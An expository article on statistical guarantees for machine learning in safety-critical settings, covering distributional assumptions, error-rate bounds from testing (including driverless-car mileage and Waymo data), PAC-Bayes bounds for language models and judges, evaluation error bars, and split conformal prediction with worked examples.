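# Robust machine learning under minimal assumptions for safety-critical use

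## What a guarantee assumes and why that matters when errors cause harm

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from example data instead of from rules written by a programmer. The resulting model takes an input, such as an X-ray image, and returns an output, such as a diagnosis. Models make mistakes, and a guarantee is a mathematical statement that the error rate stays below a certain limit if certain assumptions hold. Robust machine learning under minimal assumptions is the study of guarantees that need few and weak assumptions. Many of its methods treat the model as a black box, meaning they use only its inputs and outputs and assume nothing about its inner workings.

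The assumptions matter most in safety-critical uses, where a system's failure can cause death, serious injury or comparable damage. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) lists flight control, ventilators, radiation therapy machines, train braking and reactor shutdown as examples. Engineers in these fields try to identify every harm a system could cause, estimate how likely and how severe each would be, and change the design until the risk is low enough for society to tolerate. This approach has made commercial jet aviation so safe that, at the 2022 accident rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

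Machine learning does not come close to such figures. The National Academies committee compares a leading image classifier, which correctly labels 97.0% of the pictures in the ImageNet test collection, with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The classifier's error rate is thirty million times too high. The comparison is rough, since wrong labels on a fixed set of pictures are not the same as failures of a working system, and the classifier dates from 2019. But a model with a thousandth of its errors would still have an error rate 30,000 times too high. The committee concludes that machine learning alone cannot close the gap and that the surrounding system has to make up the difference. A car might carry radar and lidar in case its camera fails, or slow down whenever its vision component reports high uncertainty. Slowing down in this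 way works only if the reported uncertainty is right, which is why engineers want guarantees for it.

In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) reports committee member Thomas Dietterich's view that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

### What an assumption buys

Suppose a car's sensor measures the distance to the vehicle ahead. Its errors average zero, and their standard deviation (the square root of the average squared error) is 10 centimetres. How often will the sensor be wrong by more than 30 centimetres, or three standard deviations?

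If the errors follow the Gaussian bell curve, the chance of an error beyond three standard deviations is 0.27%, or one reading in 370. The Laplace distribution is also symmetric around zero but has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Under it, the chance of an error beyond *k* standard deviations is e^(−k√2), which is about 1.4% for *k* = 3, or one reading in 70.

An engineer who does not want to commit to either formula can make the weaker assumption that the distribution is unimodal, meaning that its density rises to a single peak and then falls. *The Three Sigma Rule* (Pukelsheim, 1994) gives an elementary proof that the chance is then at most 4/(9*k*²) once *k* exceeds 1.63. At three standard deviations, this bound is 4/81, or 4.9%.

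With no assumption about the distribution's shape, Chebyshev's inequality still limits the chance of an error at least *k* standard deviations in size to 1/*k*², which is 11.1% for *k* = 3. If a fraction *p* of the errors are at least three standard deviations in size, they contribute at least 9*p* times the variance to the average squared error. That average equals the variance, so *p* cannot exceed 1/9. No tighter limit is possible without further assumptions, because one distribution reaches this limit exactly. Its error is zero eight times in nine and plus or minus three standard deviations otherwise.

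| Assumption about the errors | Beyond 3 standard deviations | Beyond 5 | Margin for one error in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.27% | 0.00006% | 6.1 standard deviations |
| Laplace | 1.4% | 0.085% | 14.7 |
| Unimodal | at most 4.9% | at most 1.8% | about 21,000 |
| Finite variance only | at most 11.1% | at most 4% | about 31,600 |

The assumption matters more for rarer events. Chebyshev's bound is about 41 times the Gaussian probability at three standard deviations and about 70,000 times at five. For the target of one in a billion, an engineer who assumes Gaussian errors allows for an error of 61 centimetres, while one who relies on Chebyshev's bound allows for more than three kilometres.

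Large errors tend to be more common in practice than a Gaussian distribution predicts. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) collected 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities and divided the difference between each pair of measurements of the same quantity by their combined stated uncertainty. If the errors were Gaussian, 0.27% of these ratios would exceed three. Bailey found 7.4% in medicine, 8.2% in nuclear physics and 23% in comparisons between laboratories that had measured the same thing without seeing each other's results. The last figure is twice what Chebyshev's inequality permits for any distribution, so the stated uncertainties must have been too small. Even the bottom row of the table therefore rests on an assumption that can fail, namely that the variance is finite and the engineer knows what it is.

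### A ladder of assumptions

The sensor example also assumed that future errors will behave like the ones already measured. Assumptions about how the data arise matter as much as assumptions about their shape, and it helps to rank both kinds together, from strongest to weakest.

A parametric model makes the strongest assumption. The engineer assumes that the distribution follows a formula with a few unknown numbers, such as a Gaussian's mean and standard deviation. A modest amount of data is enough to estimate these numbers, and the engineer can then use the formula to calculate any property of the distribution, including the probability of events that nobody has observed.

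The next assumption is that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Every data point comes from the same distribution, which may have any shape, and no point depends on the others. Drawing a card, putting it back and reshuffling before the next draw produces i.i.d. data.

Exchangeability is a slightly weaker condition, requiring only that reordering the data leaves their joint probability unchanged. Formally, (Z₁, …, Zₙ) has the same distribution as (Z_π(1), …, Z_π(n)) for every permutation π. All i.i.d. data are exchangeable, but cards dealt *without* replacement are exchangeable and not i.i.d., since an ace on the first draw makes an ace on the second less likely. Barber's *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction* gives an example of data that are not exchangeable, a time series whose neighbouring values depend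 on each other. Successive frames from a car's camera are like this.

An even weaker assumption is that distribution shift, the difference between the data used for training or calibration and the data met in use, is bounded. One measure of this shift is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If that distance is 0.02, an error rate of 10% can rise to 12% at most. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of reliability by a weighted sum of such distances, with no assumption about how the data points depend on one another. The bound is informative only if the sum is small, so anyone who relies on it implicitly assumes a small sum.

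At the bottom stands an arbitrary sequence. The data need not follow any probability law, and an opponent may even choose them.

A distribution-free guarantee holds whatever probability distribution produced the data, but it can still depend on other assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) uses the term for guarantees that also hold for any fitted model and any sample size. Its main subject is conformal prediction, which turns a model's output into a set of candidate answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Its basic results still require i.i.d. or exchangeable data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) calls exchangeability "one very strong assumption" and points to systems, such as those in reinforcement learning, that choose their next data point and so change the distribution they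 learn from.

### What a guarantee promises

Two guarantees with the same percentage can promise quite different things. Imagine a delivery company that quotes every customer a time window and advertises that nine parcels in ten arrive within it. The company chose the width of the window from a sample of past deliveries. In the vocabulary of the field that sample is the calibration set: labelled data kept out of training and used to set a threshold or bound. The probability that the window contains the true arrival time is its coverage. The accepted miss rate, here 10%, is the risk tolerance, with the symbol α. (Risk itself is the expected value of a chosen loss on new data; when the loss is one for a miss and zero for a hit, risk is just the miss rate.)

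The advertisement could mean any of the following.

- A marginal guarantee holds on average over all customers and over all the calibration sets that the company might have drawn. If nine customers in ten live in town and receive 95% of their parcels on time, the rest can live in the country and receive 45%, and the average is still 90%.
- A calibration-conditional guarantee concerns the one sample that the company did draw. With 95% confidence, say, the window based on that sample will catch at least 90% of future parcels.
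- A group-wise guarantee gives town customers 90% and country customers 90%, each counted separately.
- A guarantee for each input gives 90% to this address, at this hour, in this weather.
- A long-run average guarantee says that over many deliveries about nine in ten arrived on time, whatever the weather did. All the misses may have fallen in the week before Christmas.

The marginal version is P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where X is the input, Y is the true answer and C(X) is the set or interval that the method returns. The per-input version is P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x. A patient or a passenger would want the per-input version, but no method can provide it in a useful form for continuously varying inputs unless the user assumes more than i.i.d. data.

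The guarantee a user can get thus depends on the assumptions. Exchangeable data are enough for a marginal guarantee, but a calibration-conditional one needs i.i.d. data. Suppose a crate holds 100 parts, exactly ten of them defective, and an inspector tests 99 in random order. The marginal statement that the untested part has a 10% chance of being defective is true before testing. After testing, the chance is 100% if the inspector found nine defects and zero if the inspector found ten. The same would happen in a crate of a million parts with the same share of defects if all but one were tested. This cannot happen with i.i.d. data because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, a large calibration set comes to resemble the distribution behind it. An arbitrary sequence has no such distribution, so only a guarantee on the long-run average remains.

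### Why models of the data are hard to defend in safety-critical work

Barber points out that testing a parametric model's assumptions, the natural way to defend it, may itself detect violations only under further assumptions. Tests are also weakest where safety engineers need them most. Among a thousand readings from the distance sensor, one would expect about three beyond three standard deviations if the errors are Gaussian and about fourteen if they are Laplace, which is a visible difference. Beyond five standard deviations, the expected number is below one in both cases, although the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 1,500. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, notes that where data are rare, the answer depends on the assumption. Serious failures are rare by design. Training adds to the problem because, as the National Academies committee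 observes, learning methods reach low overall error by giving up accuracy on unusual cases in exchange for accuracy on common ones.

Environments also change. The committee describes a medical imaging system that is trained on patients at a university hospital and then used in a hospital for veterans or in a rural area. Cases that were rare in training become common, and the error rate rises. Other shifts arise when the training data don't cover all the conditions of use, or when they come from a simulator because the real event is too dangerous to stage. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, warns that in medicine each new patient might lie outside the distribution of the training data.

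The National Academies committee considers it impossible at present to find gaps and errors in a large neural network by inspecting its millions or billions of numerical parameters. Formal verification, which proves properties of a program mathematically, is very difficult to scale, according to *Science of Safe AI*. These limitations are one practical reason to use black-box methods, whose guarantees do not depend on anyone understanding the network.

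Designers also cannot list every condition that a system will meet. For a learned component, training examples replace the written specification used in ordinary software, and no set of examples contains every combination of inputs. Even careful experts overlook relevant conditions. Bailey recalls that nobody thought about the local railway for the first five years of the LEP particle collider. Current leaking from the electric line was flowing through the vacuum pipe and disturbing the magnetic field, which affected measurements of a particle's mass. A detector for unfamiliar inputs is a natural safeguard, but the National Academies committee notes that a learned detector can miss a new object that differs from familiar ones in a way that never varied in training.

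Most of this also counts against assuming i.i.d. data. Moving from one hospital to another breaks exchangeability just as it breaks a Gaussian model, and the committee notes that existing statistical guarantees rely on assumptions that are violated in practice. A distribution-free method removes the need to defend the shape of the distribution, but the engineer must still defend the claim that the calibration data resemble the data in use, or else make a weaker assumption and accept a weaker guarantee.

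### The case for assuming more

The first advantage of strong assumptions is needing less data. If an engineer assumes the errors are Gaussian, a few dozen readings give a usable estimate of their mean and standard deviation, from which the engineer can compute the error that only one reading in a thousand exceeds. Without a formula for the distribution, the engineer has to collect thousands of readings to estimate that error directly.

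Nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion by counting failures in a few thousand tests. Testers also need a model that connects the events they can observe with the ones they cannot, such as a model of a distribution's tail or of how separate safeguards fail together. Sometimes there is good reason to trust such a model. Physics, for example, explains why counts of radioactive decays follow the Poisson distribution. Parametric models need not be optimistic, either. Bailey found that Student-t distributions, whose tails are adjustable, fitted the disagreements between measurements well, with tails far heavier than a Gaussian's.

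Stronger assumptions also make it possible to answer more questions. If the distribution is smooth, so that similar inputs have similar outcomes, a statistician can often estimate the average outcome for a given input with a guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that some kinds of inference are harder or impossible without such conditions. The National Academies committee also warns that a single model built to withstand every change in distribution may be extremely conservative and therefore perform poorly.

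An engineer can often use a strong assumption without making the guarantee depend on it. In conformal prediction, a detailed model of the data may shape the prediction sets, but the coverage guarantee requires only exchangeability. The sets are small when the model is good and grow when it is bad, perhaps until they are useless, but the marginal error rate stays within α as long as the data are exchangeable.

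## Bounding an error rate from test results

The simplest guarantee with few assumptions comes from testing a trained model on *n* labelled cases that played no part in its training. The share of failures estimates the true failure rate, and a confidence bound adds a margin for chance variation in the sample. The model can be a black box. If the test cases are i.i.d. draws from the conditions of use, the labels are right and nobody adjusts the model after seeing the results, a 95% bound holds for at least 95% of the test sets that might have been drawn.

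### Two bounds and the rule of three

Hoeffding's inequality works for any loss between zero and one. If R is the risk and R̂ is the average loss on the test cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ

R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The proof uses the fact that the loss lies between zero and one, so for any s > 0, the expected value of e^(s(R − loss)) is at most e^(s²/8). The cases are independent, so these expectations multiply, and the expected value of e^(sn(R − R̂)) is at most e^(ns²/8). The probability that a nonnegative quantity is at least *c* is at most its expected value divided by *c*, for any *c* > 0. The chance that R exceeds R̂ by ε or more is therefore at most e^(ns²/8 − snε). This bound is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²), and setting it equal to δ gives the formula.

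With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. To bound the rate from below as well, an engineer splits the remaining 5% between the two bounds, which widens the margin to 1.4 points.

Hoeffding's margin is the same whether half the cases fail or none do, which is wasteful when failures are rare. The Clopper–Pearson bound applies only to pass-or-fail results, but it uses their exact distribution. After *k* failures in *n* tests, the upper bound is the rate *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would have had probability δ:

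Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases out of *n*. If the true rate were any higher, so good a result would have been less likely than δ.

With no failures, the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n), which is slightly less than ln(1/δ)/n. For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so no failures in *n* trials gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three.

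| Failures in 1,000 tests | Hoeffding, 95% upper bound | Clopper–Pearson, 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 0.47% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 13.9% | 11.7% |

The rule can also be used to choose the size of a test. To show that a failure rate is below *p*, an engineer needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure. The number of trials needed rises to about 4.7/*p* if there is one failure and 6.3/*p* if there are two.

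### How far a driverless car must drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Treat each mile as a trial with failure probability F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A car with that rate completes *n* miles without a death with probability (1 − F)ⁿ, and this falls to 5% at

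n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance of roughly 275 million miles. This assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, requires data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles to observe at the human rate.

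Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objected that RAND and others had calculated figures in the billions using a Gaussian approximation that is inaccurate for small counts. Using exact limits, Young found that millions of miles were enough in California, the United States as a whole and China, but that 1.9 billion were needed in Sweden, where roads are safer. The figure of 275 million does not depend on the approximation because it comes from the binomial distribution.

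Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles when RAND's report appeared. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026, according to figures it announced that September (Waymo, 2026). That is almost exactly the distance in RAND's report.

Waymo's driving record is strong evidence that its cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction. This implies about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. For 3 observed crashes, the upper limit on the expected number at 95% confidence is 7.8, or 13% of the human benchmark.

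The evidence on deaths is much weaker. RAND's distance applies only if nobody dies, and at least one person has. *Data*, an Arizona newspaper article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Waymo may not be to blame, but this death counts because the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would average about three deaths in 271 million miles and would have at most one about a fifth of the time. After one death, the 95% upper bound is 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the national rate.

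The national rate is only a rough comparison because it includes freeways and country roads, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. It also counts a death once even if two vehicles crashed, whereas a fleet's record includes every fatal crash that involves one of its cars. Waymo reports no separate result for deaths because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference. It cites instead a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence assumes that the simulator is accurate, an assumption that counting crashes on the road avoids.

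Most of these figures come from the company. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS excluded incidents that a human driver would not normally report to the police. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin, where the sample was small, their crash rate was 4% higher.

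### When the system or the road changes

An error bound from test results applies only to the system as tested. Koopman (2025) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update or change in the operating environment may invalidate earlier experience. Koopman adds that the human baseline varies a lot and that companies have an incentive to pick one that makes their systems look good.

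In reply to the first point, Waymo says that researchers routinely pool data across versions, and even across manufacturers, when they study safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Splitting the miles by release would leave too few in each group. Waymo also tests each new release against separate acceptance criteria before putting it on the road.

Pooling is a sound way to measure the effect of the whole programme so far, but the resulting bound applies to an average over releases, weighted by miles driven. A release that drove 1% of the miles could be several times worse than the others and barely move the average. Testing one release alone takes longer for rarer events. Waymo (2026) says that its cars drive more than four million miles a week. To show that a release has fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, the rule of three requires about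 14 million miles without one, or three and a half weeks of driving. For deaths, the required 275 million miles would take well over a year, by which time the software would have changed again. The safety case for the latest release therefore depends on its similarity to earlier releases and on tests before release, and monitoring in use has to catch the problems that these miss.

Waymo says its results held up on new roads as it added airports and the city of Atlanta. It had no serious crashes in Atlanta when 1.2 were expected, but this is very weak evidence, because drivers exactly as safe as the benchmark would have none 30% of the time. Crashes in which an airbag deploys are more common, so they provide better evidence. They were 94% rarer than among human drivers, a statistically significant difference.

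Even so, five cities are not a random sample of all cities, and the comparison covers surface streets only. A system can also accidentally enter conditions that the test did not cover. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, from Understanding AI, describes a Waymo car that was not cleared for freeways but drove onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge because of a routing error. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp. About two minutes later, a driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Testing on city streets could not have bounded the rate of such an event, however many miles it covered.

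### One failure in a billion hours

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered the requirement that aircraft control software have at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years, under realistic conditions and with no changes to the software.

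Butler and Finelli point out that redundancy reduces the testing needed only if the programs fail independently. If two separately written programs each fail in one hour out of 31,600, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Verifying each program alone takes about 95,000 hours, which is feasible with a few dozen copies. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and the only direct way to show that joint failures are rare enough is to run both programs together for billions of hours, which redundancy was meant to avoid.

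### Bounds from the training data

Held-out tests use labelled cases that could have improved the model. A bound based on the training results avoids this, but it must correct for how the parameters were selected. Training selects parameters that do well on the training cases, so the error rate on those cases is lower than the error rate to expect on new ones.

The simplest way is a finite-class bound. Suppose that training picks one model from a list of M that was fixed in advance. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to every model on the list, allowing each a probability of δ/M of being wrong. All M bounds then hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and so the bound holds for whichever model training picks:

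R ≤ R̂ + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2^32,000,000 different forms, so ln M is about 22 million. With 10,000 training cases, the margin is about 3,300 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Reducing the margin to 1.4 points would take about 60 billion training cases. With a held-out test, 10,000 cases are enough for that margin because the list contains only one model.

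The models on the list need not have equal shares of δ. If the engineer gives model *h* the share P(h)·δ, where the weights P(h) add up to at most one and do not depend on the data, then ln(1/P(h)) takes the place of ln M. A natural choice is to give more weight to models with a short description. If *h* compresses to a code of L bits, its weight can be 2^(−L), and the bound becomes

R ≤ R̂ + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

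The margin depends on the length of the network's compressed code, regardless of how many parameters the network has. A network that compresses to 1,000 bits has a margin of 19 percentage points on 10,000 cases. If the engineer fixed the network beforehand, it needs no description, and the bound reduces to Hoeffding's.

PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this idea ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). The engineer chooses a distribution P over models before seeing the data, and training returns another distribution Q. The bound applies to the average risk of models drawn from Q, and its penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q has moved from P. If Q puts all its weight on one model h, the penalty is again ln(1/P(h)).

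Such bounds were vacuous for realistic networks until recently. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) credits Dziugaite and Roy with a non-vacuous bound for a neural network in 2017. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used compression to obtain non-vacuous bounds for networks of practical size, though its authors called these bounds "far from tight". By 2022, a better compression method gave a bound of 40.9% on the error rate of one ImageNet classifier.

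The first non-vacuous bounds for language models, in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), treated whole documents as the independent data points. A training set contains far fewer documents than a model has parameters, so the models needed extreme compression and wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) instead used tokens, the words and word fragments that a model predicts one at a time, and gave non-vacuous bounds for models with 70 billion parameters.

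Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, give a typical calculation. They measure loss in nats per token. A loss of *x* nats means the model gave the actual next token a probability of e^(−x), averaged geometrically. Guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 11 nats. With three bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, the training loss is about 2 nats and the certified margin above it is 1.8 nats. The model therefore gives the right token a typical probability of 14% on its training data, and the bound guarantees at least about 2%.

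Most of that margin comes from the length of the code. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shortens it by describing how a model learned instead of listing its parameters. A student model generates candidate training samples from its own predictions, and a teacher model trained on real data selects which ones the student learns from. Anyone with the student's starting point and the list of selections can rebuild the student exactly. The selections take few bits to record because the two models' predictions mostly agree. For models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, the code takes roughly one bit per parameter. Using that figure in Finzi and colleagues' formula and dropping their allowance for rounding the parameters cuts the margin from 1.8 to about 0.7 nats. Qiu and colleagues also found that the bound tightens as models grow.

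These results help explain why large models generalise, but they are hard to use in a safety argument. The guarantee covers the student, not the teacher. It also concerns the average loss if each token were redrawn after the same preceding text. That is quite different from the chance that a model gives a dangerous answer to a new question.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) come closer to practical use in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They certify judges, which are language models that classify another model's answers as safe or unsafe. An existing judge usually needs only a small adjustment to follow new guidelines, so they freeze the original and compress only the adjustment. In one configuration, they adapted a judge with eight billion parameters by training 32 numbers and storing each in two bits. Sharing one scale factor across all layers cut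 the description of the adjustment from 576 bits to 80.

If a judge with an 80-bit adjustment misclassified 5% of 10,000 training pairs, the training-data formula would bound its true error rate at 8.0%. A Clopper–Pearson bound from 10,000 held-out pairs with the same error rate would be 5.4%. The training-data bound is looser, but it allows every label to be used for training, which may make it preferable when labels are scarce.

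The certificate still assumes i.i.d. data. It holds for one fixed generator of answers and one distribution of prompts, so even a new system prompt requires a new calculation. The original judge must also be independent of the certification data. If its developers had trained it on the same benchmark, the 80 bits would not account for everything it had learned from those cases.

### Error bars for tests of language models

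Most developers who report uncertainty for language-model tests use a normal approximation, R̂ ± 1.96·√(R̂(1 − R̂)/n). *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows how it fails on small tests. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, R̂ = 0 and the interval has zero width, as if the model were certain never to err. The rule of three still allows an error rate of about 14%. In the paper's simulations with known error rates, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions.

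Some statisticians consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide and recommend approximate intervals such as Wilson's, or a simple Bayesian interval. That is reasonable advice for ranking models, but a safety argument may need the extra width. With no failures in *n* tests, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound is about 2.7/*n*. If the true rate is 2.8/*n*, there is a 6% chance of seeing no failures and getting a bound that is too low, which exceeds the 5% that a 95% bound should allow. The Clopper–Pearson bound has at most a 5% chance of being too low, whatever the true rate.

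All of these formulas fail if the results depend on each other. Benchmarks often include several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage gets several wrong. Repeated runs of one scenario are also dependent. Suppose a tester puts an AI agent through 50 scenarios, 20 times each, and sees no failures. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent gives a bound of 0.3%. But the runs of one scenario share its wording, tools and traps, so they provide little information about scenarios the tester did not include. A safe analysis counts each scenario once. No failures in 50 scenarios means, with 95% confidence, that at most 5.8% of new scenarios would produce any failure in 20 runs, so the failure rate per run is also at most 5.8%. Lowering this bound requires testing new scenarios, because repeating the same 50 only measures those more precisely.

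Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues tried on tests with such clusters, only a Bayesian model of the clustering had the right coverage at every sample size. It does this by assuming a formula for how difficulty varies between clusters. Counting scenarios requires no such formula, provided that the scenarios are a random sample.

### Using machine labels without trusting them

Human labels are expensive, so developers often let another model grade the answers. A grader's mistakes would bias the result if developers simply counted its verdicts. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this with a small human-labelled sample. The machine grades N cases, people grade a further *n*, and the machine grades those too. The estimate of the failure rate is

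(average machine label on the N cases) + (average of human label minus machine label on the *n* cases).

The second term measures the machine grader's bias and removes it, so the estimate is correct on average however bad the grader is, as long as both groups of cases are random samples from the same population. For example, if the grader calls every case safe, the first term is zero and the second is the ordinary human estimate.

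A good machine grader makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the true failure rate is 10%, people label 1,000 cases, and a machine labels 100,000. The human labels alone give a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. If the machine disagrees with people on 4% of cases, the combined margin is about 1.25 points, the same as 2,200 human labels would give. If it disagrees on more than about 9%, the simple formula gives a wider margin than the human labels alone.

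The gain is smallest for rare failures that the grader always misses, which is where safety engineers would most like to have it. Only the human sample can reveal these failures. If people find none among 1,000 cases, their rate may still be as high as 0.3%, however many cases the machine has graded. The usual confidence intervals for this method also rely on a normal approximation, which has the weakness that Bowyer and colleagues describe. If the human sample contains no disagreements with the grader, the estimated uncertainty about the grader drops to zero.

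### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A developer may test a model on 10,000 queries and then release it to users who send a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict behavior at the larger scale from the smaller test. They estimate each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, rather than recording whether its answer was harmful. This gives more information than a count of failures, because a query with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer will almost always pass a single test, but its probability can still be measured.

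Jones and colleagues then look at the queries with the highest probabilities. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the upper tail has a simple shape for many distributions. After a suitable transformation of the probabilities, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given level falls roughly along a straight line. The researchers fit that line to the riskiest test queries and extend it to estimate how risky the worst query in a much larger set will be. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

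If test queries and user queries are drawn independently from the same distribution, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of user queries are riskier than the worst of 10,000 test queries. That could still be about 300 in a million user queries, and the rule doesn't limit how risky those are. The forecast estimates their risk by assuming that the tail of the distribution keeps its shape beyond the data.

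The assumption is plausible if the worst queries are more extreme versions of the bad ones testers have seen, but it fails if they work differently. Suppose one query in a million contains a phrase that always triggers a harmful answer. A test of 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing it, in which case the fitted line would be the same as if the phrase didn't exist. Jones and colleagues' successful forecasts are evidence that the assumption held for the behaviours and queries they studied. A developer who extends the line to a new model or another kind of harm has to argue separately that no such trigger exists outside the test data.

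## Conformal prediction: sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate

With conformal prediction, an engineer chooses an error rate α in advance, rather than measuring it afterward with a test. The method then produces sets of candidate answers large enough to miss the true answer at most that often on average. The set "pneumonia or bronchitis" is less informative to a doctor than "pneumonia" alone, but it is more likely to include the right diagnosis.

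Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. Angelopoulos and colleagues relate it to tolerance regions, a statistical idea from the 1940s. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method, dates from 2002.

### Split conformal prediction step by step

The engineer keeps *n* labelled cases out of training as a calibration set and trains any model on the rest.

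1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number saying how badly a candidate answer *y* fits the model's prediction for the input *x*. If the model predicts a number f(x), the simplest score is the absolute error |y − f(x)|.
2. Compute the score of each calibration case, using its true answer.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one of rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold *q*.
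4. For a new input *x*, output every answer *y* whose score s(x, y) is at most *q*.

Suppose a car's software estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead from a camera image, and the engineers have 19 calibration images for which they know the true distance. With α = 0.1, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The absolute errors in centimetres, in order, are

3, 5, 8, 11, 14, 18, 21, 25, 30, 34, 41, 47, 55, 62, 74, 88, 105, **140**, 260.

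The 18th smallest is 140. When the model estimates 32 metres for a new image, the output is the interval from 30.6 to 33.4 metres.

If the answer is a label instead of a number, only the score changes. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) begin *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* with a score of one minus the probability the classifier gives to the true label. If the 18th smallest of 19 such scores is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For an image that the classifier rates 55% pedestrian, 30% cyclist, 10% motorcyclist and 5% animal, the set is {pedestrian, cyclist}. For an image rated 97% pedestrian, it is {pedestrian}. The sets contain the true label at the chosen rate even if the classifier's probabilities are badly wrong, because the calibration cases determine the cut-off.

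### Why the coverage is right

The proof ranks the new case's score, computed with its true answer, together with the *n* calibration scores, assuming for now that no two scores are equal. The score function is fixed after training, so if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, their scores are too. The new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1. This is the only step that uses exchangeability.

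The set contains the true answer if the new score is at most *q*, the *k*-th smallest calibration score. That happens exactly when the new score is among the *k* smallest of all *n* + 1, so

P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1), so the coverage is also below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). In the example with 19 scores, the coverage is 18/20, or exactly 90%.

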